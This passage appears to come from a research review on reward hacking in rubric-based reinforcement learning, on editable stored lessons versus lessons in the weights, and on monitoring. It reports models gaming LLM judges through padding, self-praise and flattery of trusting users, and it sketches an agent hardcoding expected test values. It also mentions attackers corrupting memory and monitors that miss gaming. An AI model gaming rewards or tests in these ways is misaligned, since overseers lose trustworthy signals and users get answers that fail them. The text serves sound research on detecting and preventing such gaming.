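The largest experiments on gaming a judge that uses language come from training on rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge was either a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judge's verdicts.

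At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend | Between 19% and 28%, with no upward trend |

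By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the apparent new progress was therefore false. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, followed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

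The judges gave false credit even though they had to write an explanation with every verdict. In 36% of the false credits, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the judge treated something the answer had left out as if it were there, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. These are reading errors, so they would also make a written critique worse. For example, a judge that overlooks a missing drug dose will not tell the model to add it.

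Even an accurate judge can give misleading scores if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on things it should avoid, so adding material was an easy way to raise the score. A critique based on the same rubric would probably praise the extra material too.

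The panel consisted of language models, which may share some of the training judge's errors. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reduced this uncertainty by introducing errors deliberately. One judge scored responses against a rubric, and another added 0.5 whenever a response had a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs. On HealthBench, a model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without the bonus and 42.8 before training.

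The model discovered some features much sooner than others. On medical questions, it began exploiting the bonus for blessings at around step 68 and the bonus for self-praise at around step 460. Early in training, blessings appeared about equally often in good and bad answers, but self-praise was more common in bad ones. Training for better answers therefore initially discouraged self-praise.

Researchers have also tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't rely on the same trick every time. They scored all responses to a prompt on the same criteria, which kept GRPO's comparisons fair. On science questions, ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score that a stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. But that score was still 16.4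 points below its peak, compared with a 21.5-point drop in ordinary training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

All three training experiments used GRPO. They show that language doesn't protect a judge from being fooled, but they don't measure whether a model exploits the judge more slowly when it learns from comments instead of scores. Researchers could test this using Wang and colleagues' planted errors. They could train one model with FCP and another with GRPO, both with a judge that wrongly rewards self-praise, and see which model starts to praise itself first.

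### Reading and editing a lesson

The case for inspection starts from a plain difference between a stored instruction and the same instruction distilled into a model's weights. Suppose a system has learned the rule "agree with users who don't check the advice they get":

| Task | Rule in a prompt or memory file | Rule in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Find it | Read the file | Test the model on users who check advice and users who don't |
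| Change it | Edit the line | Train again and check for side effects |
| Remove it | Delete the line | Train the behaviour away and test whether it has gone |

The first row matters most, because a tester who doesn't suspect the rule has no reason to compare those two groups of users.

This rule resembles one from *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, in which Caleb Biddulph and colleagues created three tasks with rewards that a model could exploit. In one, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the reward was higher when the model agreed with users whose past conversations showed that they trusted AI advice. The researchers used GEPA to improve the model's prompt for each task, and trained other models on the same tasks by reinforcement learning.

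GEPA's prompt for the task with trusting users explicitly told the model to check the user's history, reject the idea if the user tended to consult professionals, and confirm it if the user tended to follow advice without question. Across the three tasks, most of the prompts that led to frequent exploitation described the exploitation openly. Models that learned to exploit the reward at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning, and almost never mentioned treating trusting users differently.

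The prompts were readable enough that Biddulph and colleagues could then have a model delete the parts that described the exploit. This generally reduced exploitation while keeping useful advice, such as how to structure a response.

In two of the three tasks, however, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. After the editing model removed the main description of the exploit, some leftover phrases still encouraged it indirectly. A prompt also may not mention something the model already does without being told. In an early version of one task, the model was supposed to criticise its own work but often didn't, even before GEPA changed the prompt. Biddulph and colleagues also chose tasks in which a model could exploit the reward without reasoning about it, which made written reasoning less likely to reveal the exploit.

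These experiments compare prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning, but don't test models with the same prompt distilled into their weights. It is reasonable to infer that distilling a rule makes it harder to find, but the experiments don't measure how much harder. A commenter suggested distilling the edited prompt into the weights to save computation. A developer who did this would know what the prompt contained, but would still have to test what the model had learned from it.

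Stored text can also become hard to read. *PREFPO* reports that existing optimisers produced prompts that were up to 14.7 times as long as the originals, or in which 34% of the content was repetitive. Someone who can check every line of a one-page prompt is likely to miss something when it grows to fifteen pages.

### Whether agents follow what they store

A readable lesson is useful to an overseer only if the agent acts on it. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of four kinds of agent to see whether the agents' performance changed. The memories were either full records of successful attempts or short lessons drawn from past attempts.

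Agents relied on the full records. When Zhao and colleagues emptied them or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks, the agents' performance fell sharply on most tasks, but altering the short lessons usually made little difference.

ReasoningBank provides a cleaner test because it gives the agent lessons without full records. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four kinds of website task. But replacing them with unrelated advice, or even with strings of symbols such as "%$#&", barely changed the success rate and sometimes raised it slightly. Some of ReasoningBank's reported improvement may therefore come from having extra text in the prompt rather than from what the lessons say. Results for larger and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, were similar.

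Zhao and colleagues give three reasons. Many lessons are too vague to guide a decision, models are influenced more by the immediate situation than by retrieved advice, and on some tasks a model can already succeed without help. The first reason may explain why editing worked for Biddulph and colleagues, whose prompts contained detailed instructions for one task. A typical lesson might be only to check the page carefully.

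The tests measure success rates, not individual decisions. A lesson that changes what an agent does on one task in fifty could be dangerous without visibly changing the average. An overseer shouldn't assume that a lesson matters because it is in the file, or that it is harmless because removing it doesn't change the average. The most reliable check is to run the agent with and without the lesson on tasks where it applies. This is easy when the lesson is a line of text that someone can delete in seconds, but there is no simple way to switch off one lesson in the weights.

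### Errors that stay in memory

Suppose a coding agent passes a test by copying the expected answers into its function and saves the lesson "match the values in the test file". The lesson works on that test, so a system that saves whatever succeeds will keep it. The agent may then use it on later tasks and produce functions that pass their tests but fail for real users.

*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) identifies a central problem for agents that learn from their own experience, which is that improvement on one task is an unreliable reason to save a lesson. Many lessons that seem useful contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. The paper's method tries to disprove a lesson before saving it, and checks whether the lesson makes the agent worse at tasks it could already do. The paper reports better performance and fewer harmful memories than with earlier memory systems.

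A mistaken note in the system's memory can affect every task for which the system retrieves it, while a mistaken score affects only one update unless the judge keeps making the same mistake. However, someone who finds the note can remove it immediately. An attacker can also corrupt a memory deliberately, and the damage may then spread across many later sessions.

### A reason to check and a trend to watch

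An overseer who reads "Correct, and keeps the original order" can run the function on a list such as 3, 1, 3 and see whether it returns 3, 1. A score of 9 out of 10 contains no specific claim to test. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 false credits by type by giving a model the training judge's explanation for each one and the panel's reasons for rejecting it. With scores alone, they could have counted the disagreements, but explaining them would have been harder.

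However, a judge's stated reason may not be what led to its verdict. An overseer can confirm that a function keeps the order, as the judge said, without learning whether the judge would notice if the next function didn't.

Scores are better for tracking trends across thousands of responses. Ye and Benton's rule of stopping when the expert's scores drop depends on such a trend. But those scores have to come from a source other than the training judge. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score for the same responses peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A developer who watched only the first score would have kept training a model that was getting worse. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, so Yang and colleagues used it only every 20 steps.

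Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning that uses the rubric but no judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated

$$\Delta = \text{average of }\big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

where o is a response, x is the question, C is the rubric, and each log-probability is an average per token. If a response averages −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the difference is −0.3. A value close to zero means that the model behaves almost the same whether or not it can see the rubric. In all four main training runs, Δ closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training score was still rising long after both had peaked.

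This warning might not work for self-distillation or context distillation. If the model absorbs the rubric itself, training improves Δ directly, whether or not the responses get better.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that an overseer needs to follow the text over time as well as the score. Two simple monitors, which read the model's output at each step separately, missed the gaming in three of six runs. The one that could also see the training score did no better. An agent detected the gaming in all six runs by comparing early responses with late ones, proposing a possible trick and then measuring how often that trick appeared. On average, it placed the start of the gaming within 20 steps of Wang and colleagues' own estimate.
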